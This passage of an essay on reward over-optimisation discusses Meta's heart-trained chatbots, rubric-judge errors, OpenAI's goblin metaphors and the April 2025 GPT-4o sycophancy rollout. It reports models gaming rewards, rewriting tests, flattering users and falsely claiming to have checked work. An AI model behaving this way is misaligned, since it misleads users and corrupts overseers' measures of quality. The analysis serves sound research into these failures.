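The gold scorer is also the main weakness of these experiments as evidence about vague criteria. It scores every answer definitely and consistently, whereas human raters judging whether an answer is "helpful" can be unsure or inconsistent. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their curves therefore show what happens when a reward model imperfectly approximates a definite standard, but not how much worse over-optimisation gets when the standard itself is vague.

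### Hearts and farewells at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart reactions tested models on real users, without a gold scorer. Han and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how heavily training rewarded predicted hearts. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training reinforced the best. A KL penalty limited the drift from the starting model. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

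| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Mistaken refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Hearts per million answers rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may have sent many. The larger gain is much more certain, with an interval of 187 to 374.

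Users would probably have noticed the change in tone first. Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The models also steered conversations towards an end. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and one answer to a user's greeting said that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. With the heavier weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's messages were unclear. Han and colleagues didn't see this repetition at the lighter weight.

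The farewells came from the reward model's training data, in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. In that data, farewells came at the end of chats that had gone well. A policy that produces farewells early copies this sign of a good chat without the good conversation that used to come before it.

Most of the extra hearts probably came from the warmer tone, since farewells can't have contributed much. The heavier weight added about 21,000 farewells per million answers. If each had twice the usual chance of a heart, that would account for roughly 21 of the 280 additional hearts. A mark can thus become nearly four times as common while adding very little to the approval the developer was trying to raise.

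The exponential formula correctly predicts the direction of this change but overestimates its size. The lighter weight multiplied the odds of a farewell by 2.8, so three times that weight should have multiplied them by 2.8 cubed, or about 22, and put a farewell in about 14% of answers. Only 2.8% of answers had one. Training presumably stopped well before the optimum, and the helpfulness reward may have limited the farewells.

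Helpfulness itself declined. Han and colleagues describe the drops as 4% and 16%, but only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores are informative. Differences of 0.07 and 0.25 imply that raters would prefer the original version's answers in about 52% and 56% of comparisons. That loss is modest, and it is a reward model's estimate, not a result from new human ratings. Some of it may have occurred because a larger share of the training effort went to hearts, which left less for helpfulness.

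The correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual hearts came from versions of the chatbot that Meta had not directly optimised for hearts, so it shows that the reward model could rank ordinary releases. A version trained to raise the predicted score is a harder test. In the two heart-trained versions, the average predicted score on the fixed test prompts rose by 18% and 33%, while the hearts users actually gave rose by 9.7% and 28%. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but the reward model still ranked the baseline and the two heart-trained versions correctly. It overestimated the gains, but users did give more hearts. The problem was that hearts were only loosely connected with what Meta wanted from a good answer.

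Length was the only mark that Han and colleagues guarded against. They made sure that the reward model's scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10), and the heart-trained versions' answers were within 2% of the original length. They took no such precaution against farewells. Developers can suppress a mark they have thought of in advance, but there are a great many marks, and it is hard to predict from a loose signal such as a heart which one will spread.

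### Length, lists, jargon and tone

Length is the best-documented mark. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters find complex answers hard to assess and take length as a sign of thoroughness. They cite experiments in which answers grew longer with each round of training, through repetition and empty phrases, and length accounted for much of the apparent improvement. Judges that score reasoning step by step also give longer steps higher scores, even when the logic is unchanged.

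A correlation between approval and length can mislead, because long answers often contain more information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to change one feature at a time. They had a language model rewrite an answer to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. They then had the result rewritten without the feature, so that both versions would show the effects of rewriting. They made 100 such pairs for each feature and had them judged by four open reward models, three commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and human raters, with three people voting on each pair.

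The models chose the list-like version in 89.5% of cases and the longer one in 60.1%. Across all five features, their choice conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. For the reward models, the conflict rate was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%. It was lowest for lists, at about 15%, because people chose the lists nearly as often as the models did.

The researchers looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from Skywork, the public collection of comparisons on which the four reward models were trained. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.18 under the Bradley–Terry model, close to the 0.2 in the example of the farewell. Preferences this slight therefore occur in real data, although other strengths of the answers with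 jargon may explain part of this one.

There is evidence that training drifts towards the outward marks of approved answers. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated jargon, people liked it less than expected from the training data. Averaged over the five features tested, the correlation between a feature and being chosen was slightly negative for humans (−0.12) but positive for reward models (0.36), which had learned to credit the features themselves. The study used only 100 artificial pairs per feature, all in English and all single questions, so the exact figures deserve less confidence than the direction.

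Retraining the reward models on examples that penalise these outward marks reduced their average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, but disagreement over length fell by only 3.4. Disagreement over lists and flattery rose slightly because the models had not been more biased than people on these to begin with, and the retraining overcorrected.

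The evidence on tone is thinner. The five features did not include a confident manner or stock disclaimers. In slides for a course on RLHF, Lambert lists "verbose, confident-sounding answers" that are no more helpful among the signs of over-optimisation, but he gives no measurement for confidence. For boilerplate, there is one suggestive example from Meta, in which a user said that their day was going badly. The reply that asked what was on their mind received a lower predicted-heart score than one that offered encouragement and then a list of support resources, which would fit almost anyone. A single pair of replies can't establish a general preference for stock passages.

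### Why a mark stops indicating quality

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sort the ways a measure can fail under Goodhart's law into four kinds. Gao and colleagues use this classification to interpret their curves, and it also helps distinguish the cases above.

In the mildest kind of over-optimisation, called *regressional*, the reward equals the true quality plus random noise, so the answers with the highest rewards are partly lucky. If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real. The reward therefore overstates the quality of these answers, but noise on its own never makes the answers worse, so it can't explain why the gold score fell.

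A *causal* failure occurs when the mark and the quality have a common cause. Informative answers tend to be long, but adding words doesn't make an answer informative. Meta's farewells are an example, since a good conversation produced both the goodbye and the heart. Much of the preference for jargon is probably another.

In an *extremal* failure, the mark is correlated with quality over the range of answers that the raters saw, but the correlation breaks down beyond it. Answers of 300 words may well be better than answers of 100, but that doesn't mean answers of 3,000 are better still. A single goodbye may please a user who is leaving, but a reward model trained on the hearts could not have learned to assess a goodbye at every turn. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their gold scores mainly to this kind of failure.

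The fourth kind, *adversarial* failure, requires the policy to manipulate the measure actively, and they thought their models too weak for that.

Collecting fresh comparisons on the policy's current answers exposes an extremal failure, because raters now see the 3,000-word answers and can reject them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k rounds, with a new reward model in each, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. Their calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round, and it shows no reduction in the losses from noise. Wang and colleagues report later experiments in which retraining slowed over-optimisation, though each round brought a smaller gain than the one before.

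### Whether a KL penalty or early stopping is enough

Existing remedies may seem sufficient. Developers can already raise β to keep the policy close to the starting model, or stop training before the answers deteriorate. Meta's results partly support this, since the lighter weight on hearts produced no repetitive goodbyes. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was an effective way to limit the damage.

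But the penalty depends only on how far the probabilities have moved, so it does not distinguish marks from virtues. Suppose a virtue is present in half of all answers before training and earns 0.2, the same reward as the farewell. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers the share of trained answers with the farewell from 36% to 1.5%, and the share with the virtue from 98% to 60%. If the reward undervalues the virtue or overvalues the mark, no choice of β corrects the mistake.

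Gao and colleagues compared training runs with and without the penalty. For a given divergence from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, as stopping early would have done. The researchers warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings, so a penalty might do more under different ones.

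A KL penalty can also fail to keep answers varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the narrowing of a policy's answers to the objective of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts only if the developer has tuned it carefully. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β can even drive the policy towards a handful of answers. The exponential formula describes an ideal distribution, and if a real network can't represent it, repeating a few safe answers may be the easiest way to score well. This prediction is qualitative and assumes rewards that only mark answers right or wrong, so it may not carry over to graded approval.

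Early stopping has a different difficulty, which is that a model can acquire outward marks with little divergence from its starting point. If everything else about the answers stays the same, raising farewells from 1% to 7% of answers produces a KL divergence of about 0.08, and raising them to 36% produces about 1. Putting one in every answer produces 4.6, compared with 5.9 for selecting the best of 1,000 answers. Gao and colleagues point out that divergence isn't a reliable way to compare different methods of optimisation, but they also note that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with little divergence. An irritating habit can therefore become established while the average quality of the answers is still rising, and it will remain even if the developer stops training exactly at the peak.

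In their experiments, Gao and colleagues could find the peak using the gold scorer, but a developer has only the training reward, which keeps climbing, and whatever independent checks it can run. Under a vague criterion, those checks may disagree. One rater may think the answers became too chatty after the first thousand steps, while another still finds them stiff at the end.

New human comparisons can show where a reward model has overestimated how much people like some outward feature of an answer. They help less when people do like the feature. The raters behind the Skywork data chose the list-like answer about two times in three, so a new round of comparisons from the same raters would probably teach the next reward model to favour lists again.

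## How this differs from exploiting a learned reward model

If raters themselves prefer lists, a policy that learns to write lists hasn't exploited a mistake in the reward model. By contrast, the losses that Gao and colleagues measured came only from reward models that imperfectly copied a definite standard. Researchers call both problems reward hacking, although a more accurate reward model would fix only the second.

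### The usual definition and a test for the cause

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It occurs when optimising a proxy reward in training leads to poor performance on the true reward, which represents what the developer wants. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

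Almost any proxy reward can rise while the true reward falls, even if the proxy ranks every answer correctly. Suppose three answers deserve 10, 9 and 0 points, and a judge gives them 10, 1 and 0. A policy that always gives the 9-point answer earns a proxy reward of 1. If it switches to giving the best and worst answers half the time each, its proxy reward rises to 5 while its true reward falls from 9 to 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can assign any probabilities to its answers, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant (leaving aside proxies that restate the true reward on another scale). This makes a loss possible but not certain. In this example, a policy trained to the optimum would always give the best answer.

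The definition also requires a threshold for poor performance. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets it at the true reward earned by a base policy. In one of its examples, self-driving cars rewarded for average traffic speed block the on-ramps to a highway. Traffic on the highway speeds up, but the cars on the ramps stop, and the true reward is lower than with typical human driving. For a chat assistant, the natural base policy is the model before fine-tuning. On this stricter definition, a policy that improves and then loses half its improvement hasn't hacked its reward. The more usual sense of reward hacking includes that case, because the proxy reward kept rising while the intended objective fell.

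Neither version identifies the cause. A developer can find it by asking whether the problem would remain if a judge applied the criterion as written, without mistakes. If the problem would disappear, the cause was judge error, meaning that the judge credited answers that didn't meet the criterion. If it would remain, the cause was a criterion gap, meaning that the criterion omitted something the developer wanted. The test has no clear result where competent judges would disagree about what the criterion requires.

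A perfect learned reward model would predict the raters' choices exactly. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models scored responses higher for containing jargon or lists. The bias towards jargon was largely model error, because people didn't share it, but the bias towards lists mostly wasn't. If lists are nevertheless bad for users, the problem is using the raters' choices as the standard.

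### How a rubric can reward a false answer

Rubrics make the test easier to apply, because they state the criterion item by item. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used them to measure judge error and criterion gaps separately. In their set-up, a judge decides whether each item of a rubric holds for an answer, and the reward is

R = [Σ₊ wₖ gₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ| (1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|

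where wₖ is the weight of item k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the item holds and 0 if not. The sum Σ₊ covers items with positive weights, which describe something desirable, and Σ₋ covers items with negative weights, which describe something undesirable. An answer therefore gains by including what the rubric asks for and by avoiding what it penalises. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

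Suppose a user asks what to do about a cold. Answer A correctly explains that a virus causes it and recommends rest and fluids. Answer B says the same, recommends a saline spray as well, and explains when to see a doctor. It also falsely claims that a large dose of vitamin C cures a cold overnight.

| Item | Weight | Holds for A | Holds for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that viruses cause colds | 5 | Yes | Yes |
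| Names at least three ways to relieve symptoms | 3 | No | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends antibiotics | −1 | No | No |
| Reward | | 6/11 = 0.55 | 11/11 = 1 |

The judge has applied every item correctly, yet B, the answer with the false claim, gets full marks. This is a criterion gap. If an item for false medical claims were added with a weight of −1, B would still win by 0.92 to 0.58. The penalty would have to exceed 5 for A to win.

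A careless judge might also misapply the same rubric by counting A's two remedies as three, which would raise A's reward to 0.82. Here the mistake favours the accurate answer, but training would also reinforce inaccurate answers that benefited from the same mistake.

### When the judge is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They used the GRPO algorithm, which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. All four runs had the same settings apart from the judge and the prompts.

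A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Any disagreement between the training judge and the panel was therefore about how to apply the rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for items that the training judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. They calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

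| | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in rejected credits doesn't by itself show that the policy became better at fooling the weak judge. Training may have used up the easy, real improvements, so that mistakes made up a growing share of new credits. In science, the panel rejected most new credits from the first check onwards. The scores are clearer evidence that the training went wrong. In medicine, the weak judge's reward kept rising to the end, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. Two larger versions of the policy, with 14 and 32 billion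 parameters, showed a similar rise in rejected credits under the weak judge.

The researchers also graded the medical policies on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but its scores imply about 19%. The policy still finished above its starting point, so this measure doesn't show reward hacking by the standard of *Correlated Proxies*. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and barely declined.

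The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe the fault in each of the 53,447 credits that the judges wrongly gave across all four runs, and then sorted the descriptions. In 36.0% of cases, the judge had accepted part of what an item required, such as one of two conditions. In 34.6%, it had credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29.4%, it had accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

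Some of these cases are more clearly errors than others. Under the grading instructions, every judge had to reject an item unless the answer met all its parts, so accepting one of two conditions broke a written rule. The instructions had no similar rule about content that an answer implies without stating, so a judge that credits such content may just be more lenient than the panel.

The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 items per subject, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails and reaches 100 for perfect agreement. On the medical items, panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and the strong training judge scored 80.2. When the panel overrules the strong judge, it may be wrong about as often as the judge is, so the 15–28% of credits it rejected may overstate the errors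 that remained. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so the panel's corrections of that judge are more credible.

Two other experiments tested judge error more directly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced the error deliberately. One judge scored answers by a rubric, while another added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They trained a small policy, Qwen3-4B, on the sum and tracked the rubric score separately. They repeated this for four features on two tasks (instruction following and health advice). In six of the eight combinations, the total reward kept climbing while the rubric score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the policy never learned to exploit the bonus, perhaps because its answers rarely contained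 the feature.

In the instruction-following runs, the models began exploiting certain favoured words around step 116, but began exploiting self-praise only around step 478. Early in training, the favoured words had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise had appeared mostly in bad ones. This suggests that models exploit a judge's mistake sooner when it concerns a surface feature that already accompanies good answers. There were only six successful runs, so the pattern is tentative.

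The damage also varied with the type of bonus. Training on health advice without a bonus raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for favoured words, the score rose only to 44.4, and with a bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1, below its starting value. The "clean" judge in this experiment was a language model, so its score is also an imperfect measure of quality.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether judges gave credit based on the content the rubric required. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a rubric item and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the item but keep general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general remarks and kept the required content, the judges credited 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. The required content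 made surprisingly little difference, especially to the weaker judge.

These mistakes matter in GRPO even when the average error is small, because one wrong credit can lift an answer from below its group's average to above it. Training then reinforces an answer it should have discouraged. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with these two judges, the training reward rose while the score from three stronger judges fell.

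But some of the surviving credits may be due to the wording of the items. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation. The rubric is meant to reward asking where the patient lives, but the judge credits an answer that only notes that guidelines differ between regions. That credit is plainly an error if the item reads "asks for the patient's location", but defensible if it reads "considers the patient's location".

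### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a way to detect, without a panel, when training should stop. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and compared the probability the policy assigned to these answers with and without the rubric in the prompt. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. In all four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the measure stopped improving partway through training, while the training reward was still rising.

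The same experiment showed that much of the task was guessing the rubric's contents. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel. Without the rubric in the prompt, training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38. The starting model could evidently write much of the required content but lacked information about which points would count. For the same reason, the measure cannot detect a bad rubric, and a policy that anticipates one perfectly will get the best possible value.

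To look for such a fault, the researchers compared the starting model with the medical policy trained by the strong judge, using 500 prompts. The three panel members compared the two models' answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Excluding ties, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of 432 prompts (70%).

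The judges who worked without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The overall rating fell in all four runs, but less under the strong judge. The drop in medicine was 0.95 with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weaker one, and in science it was 0.31 and 1.65. Better judging therefore helped even by a standard outside the rubric.

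Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the composition of the rubrics is to blame. They had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items by what the judge had to check. Items that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that require the judge to verify that a statement is true, or that something undesirable is missing, carried 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, because it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

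During training, the share of "include" items that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and avoidance fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share for safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A typical disclaimer item requires the answer to advise seeing a healthcare provider before taking any action. These results are better evidence for the growth of boilerplate than the single pair of replies from Meta, although here the rubric explicitly required the boilerplate.

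The researchers also followed individual prompts through training. When an answer satisfied more of the "include" items, it tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The proportion of its claims that were false showed no relationship (−0.01). So the policy made more claims, and some of the additional ones were wrong, but each claim doesn't seem to have become more likely to be false. A false claim in medical advice can still harm the reader when it comes with several additional true ones.

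The judges' written instructions affect how to interpret the 78.4%. Even those who worked without the rubric were told to pay special attention to factual correctness, count false claims and rate conciseness. An answer that listed many items and got several wrong was supposed to score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. The experiment therefore compared two written standards, one of which penalised behaviour that the other had encouraged. It is reasonable to demand accuracy of medical advice, so the result is still good evidence of a criterion gap. It is weaker evidence of how far the trained model's answers had declined, because different instructions could have produced a different percentage.

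A repeat on HealthBench prompts gave a smaller effect. With ties excluded, judges who used the HealthBench rubrics preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts, and judges without them preferred the starting model on 57%. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this fits HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give correctness and avoidance 22.5% of the weight. The balance can explain why the two sets of judges agreed more often, but it can't explain why the answers themselves lost less quality, because the policy had never trained on those rubrics. The answers also lengthened less on these prompts, which may account for part of the difference.

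The reference judges in all these comparisons were AI models, which may share blind spots with one another and with the training judges. The checks against human experts covered individual rubric items, not the overall comparisons behind the 78.4%. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. The evidence for their explanation in terms of "include" items is correlational. They suggest testing the explanation by retraining with different weights or with added items that penalise specific faults.

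### Whether a vague criterion has a true target

Mahmoud and colleagues could name what their rubrics had neglected, because few people would defend false medical claims. With a criterion such as "playful", it may be unclear whether anything has gone wrong at all. One could even argue that over much of its range there is no target for training to miss:

1. Training misses its target only if the answers have a true score that falls while the reward rises.
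2. For a vague criterion, the true score would have to come from the meaning of the words or from what the people who use them want.
3. For many answers, neither of these settles the score.
4. Those answers therefore have no true score.
5. A policy whose answers change only within this range has missed nothing, however far its reward climbs.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The essay *Goodhart: Endgame* supports it by arguing that even knowing the exact state of someone's brain could allow different inferences about what that person wants. On this view, several of the rival accounts can be acceptable, and there need not be a single correct one that they are all guesses at. A follower of Dworkin would reject the premise, since a hard case may have a right answer that nobody can prove.

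Disagreement among raters doesn't establish the premise either, because some of it has other causes. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) calls it "task indeterminacy" when some items have more than one correct response, and warns that raters may differ because of this or simply by mistake. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish three sources of disagreement: real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and being made to pick one option when several seem reasonable.

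Forcing raters to choose can have a large effect. Suppose 40% of raters consider an answer playful, 20% consider it not playful, and 40% think either verdict reasonable. If the undecided raters say "playful" a quarter of the time, 50% of all verdicts will be "playful". If they say it three-quarters of the time, 70% will be. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, but a reward model would learn a different score. Letting raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable would reveal the undecided group.

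This also affects the choice of judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments. The model that scored best on a common measure of agreement with raters performed 34% worse than the one they selected by a method that allows for more than one reasonable verdict.

Even if the third premise is true, it covers only some cases. Some answers are clearly playful and others clearly are not, and training can move a policy from one kind to the other. A developer can recognise such a shift without a single true score, as long as every reasonable reading of the criterion ranks the new answers below the old ones. For example, a chatbot that has started saying goodbye turn after turn to a user whose messages were unclear has become worse on any reading of "helpful". The argument does hold for a shift from dry wit to wordplay, which would pass on some readings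 of "playful" and fail on others.

The argument also applies only to single answers, whereas many complaints are about a policy's habits. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether a particular goblin metaphor is playful, but hardly anyone would want goblins in a large share of unrelated answers. Judges can therefore reach a clear conclusion about a whole set of answers using a criterion that is too vague to settle any one of them.

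Designers often recognise a bad result when they see it. OpenAI writes in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, yet it removed the reward signal that favoured them. A developer's wishes can be definite before anyone asks about them, and OpenAI would presumably have said no if asked beforehand whether it wanted a model that kept bringing up goblins. This weakens one possible defence of the argument, which is that OpenAI formed its preference only after seeing the results and that another company might have kept the goblins. OpenAI itself allows that some people find them delightful.

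The argument therefore holds only for changes that some reasonable readings favour and others don't. Over-optimisation is the wrong word for those changes, since a higher reward never meant a better answer. Users may still have a complaint, because if heavy training makes the majority's preferred style nearly universal, the minority loses answers that were just as good by any standard the developer had stated.

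### Hearts, goblins and unit tests

Meta's experiment with heart reactions contains both kinds of failure. One is a criterion gap, because a perfect predictor of hearts would still have rewarded a warmer tone even when users needed something else. Han and colleagues warn that the reward model, used alone, would overweight a narrow quality, mainly positive tone.

The farewells are harder to classify. The reward model may have attributed hearts to the goodbye that users gave because the conversation was good. A perfect predictor would predict few hearts for a premature goodbye, since it pleases hardly anyone, so in that case the farewells were judge error. If users do give more hearts to a cheerful farewell, the farewells also belong to the criterion gap. Han and colleagues didn't publish the share of hearts that farewells received after training, which would help to decide between these explanations.

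The published facts about the goblins are even less conclusive. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the training signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The personality's prompt called for "playful use of language", but OpenAI hasn't published the instructions that the judge followed. If they asked for playfulness, and a goblin metaphor is playful, the judge was right and the criterion lacked a limit on repetition. If the judge favoured the words regardless of how an answer used them, it made an error. Competent judges might also disagree about whether the goblins made a given answer more playful, in which case the test would give no result for that answer.

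In programming, a developer can reward a policy for passing automatic tests, and nobody disputes whether a program has passed. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that such signals are exact but narrow, because they cover only outcomes and not how the policy reached them. A program that works only on the test inputs exploits a criterion gap, while a policy that rewrites the tests tampers with the judge. Both are serious, but the developer can usually confirm them by running the program on new inputs or restoring the original tests. When the criterion is whether an answer is playful, new judges may disagree as much as the original judges did.

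## How models win approval by flattering and misleading the people who give it

A user rating a chatbot is less detached than a rater comparing two answers to a stranger's question. The answer may be about the user's own conduct, describe work the user can't inspect, or change what the user does next. A policy can therefore raise its reward by influencing or misleading whoever gives the approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this feedback gaming in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

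Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan with an arithmetic error in the sales forecast. The chatbot could agree with the user by praising the plan, hide a fault by falsely claiming to have checked the figures, or change what the user wants by persuading them that forecasts don't matter for a young company. Each reply might earn a thumbs-up. The model need not intend any of this, because training reinforces whatever kind of answer gets approval.

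Whether a perfect judge would remove the problem depends on the route. A user who enjoys praise reports that enjoyment correctly, so rewarding it is a criterion gap. Believing the false claim about the figures is a judge error, and the user would probably withdraw the thumbs-up if they learned the truth. Persuasion is harder to classify because it changes the standard by which the user judges.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

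The best-known case of excessive agreement is ChatGPT after OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI usually tests many small changes to a model separately and then combines them into one update. This update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including changes to memory and the use of recent data. OpenAI believes that its main reward signal had been limiting flattery and that these changes together weakened it.

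OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts before release, generally looked good. The A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version, also looked good. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly identify flattery as the problem. The company had no pre-launch test for flattery, although its published specification discouraged it.

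OpenAI weighed its testers' unease against users' approval and chose to launch the new version of its model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

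Changes that look harmless separately can have this effect together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.10 lower than a frank one, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.04. After any two changes, the flattering answer still scores 0.02 lower, but after all three it scores 0.02 higher. With β at 0.02, the best policy's odds of flattery would be 0.37 times the starting model's after two changes and 2.7 times after all three.

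Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether something like this happened. The company called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change may have played a part, but it did not publish separate tests of them. Its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The thumbs ratings may have been the main cause or only a small, final one. OpenAI had also seen the memory feature make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

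OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they rely partly on the same approval that the new reward was meant to raise. A version that pleases users by flattering them will therefore tend to pass. After the incident, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

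### Why reward models favour agreement

Sycophancy, in the sense used by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, is the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied belief even when this conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. They worked out when training on approval makes it worse. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers to a prompt that agree with the user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over those answers, and m₀ the average over the answers that correct the user. The best policy changes the share of agreeing answers by

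p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where Z = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀. Sycophancy therefore rises on that prompt if m₁ is larger than m₀, and falls if it is smaller.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the starting model nearly always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge leaves training almost nothing to amplify. This holds under moderate pressure, but a small β can make even a rare behaviour common, as in the earlier farewell example, where a feature of 1% of answers spread to nearly all of them.

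Because m₁ and m₀ are averages of exponentials, a few very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 1. Correcting answers then have the higher average reward, 0.1 compared with 0.01. If half the starting model's answers agree with the user, the best policy at β = 1 agrees 48% of the time. At β = 0.1 it agrees 99% of the time, almost always with an answer that scores 1. A developer who sees sycophancy fall under light training therefore can't assume that it will keep falling under heavier training.

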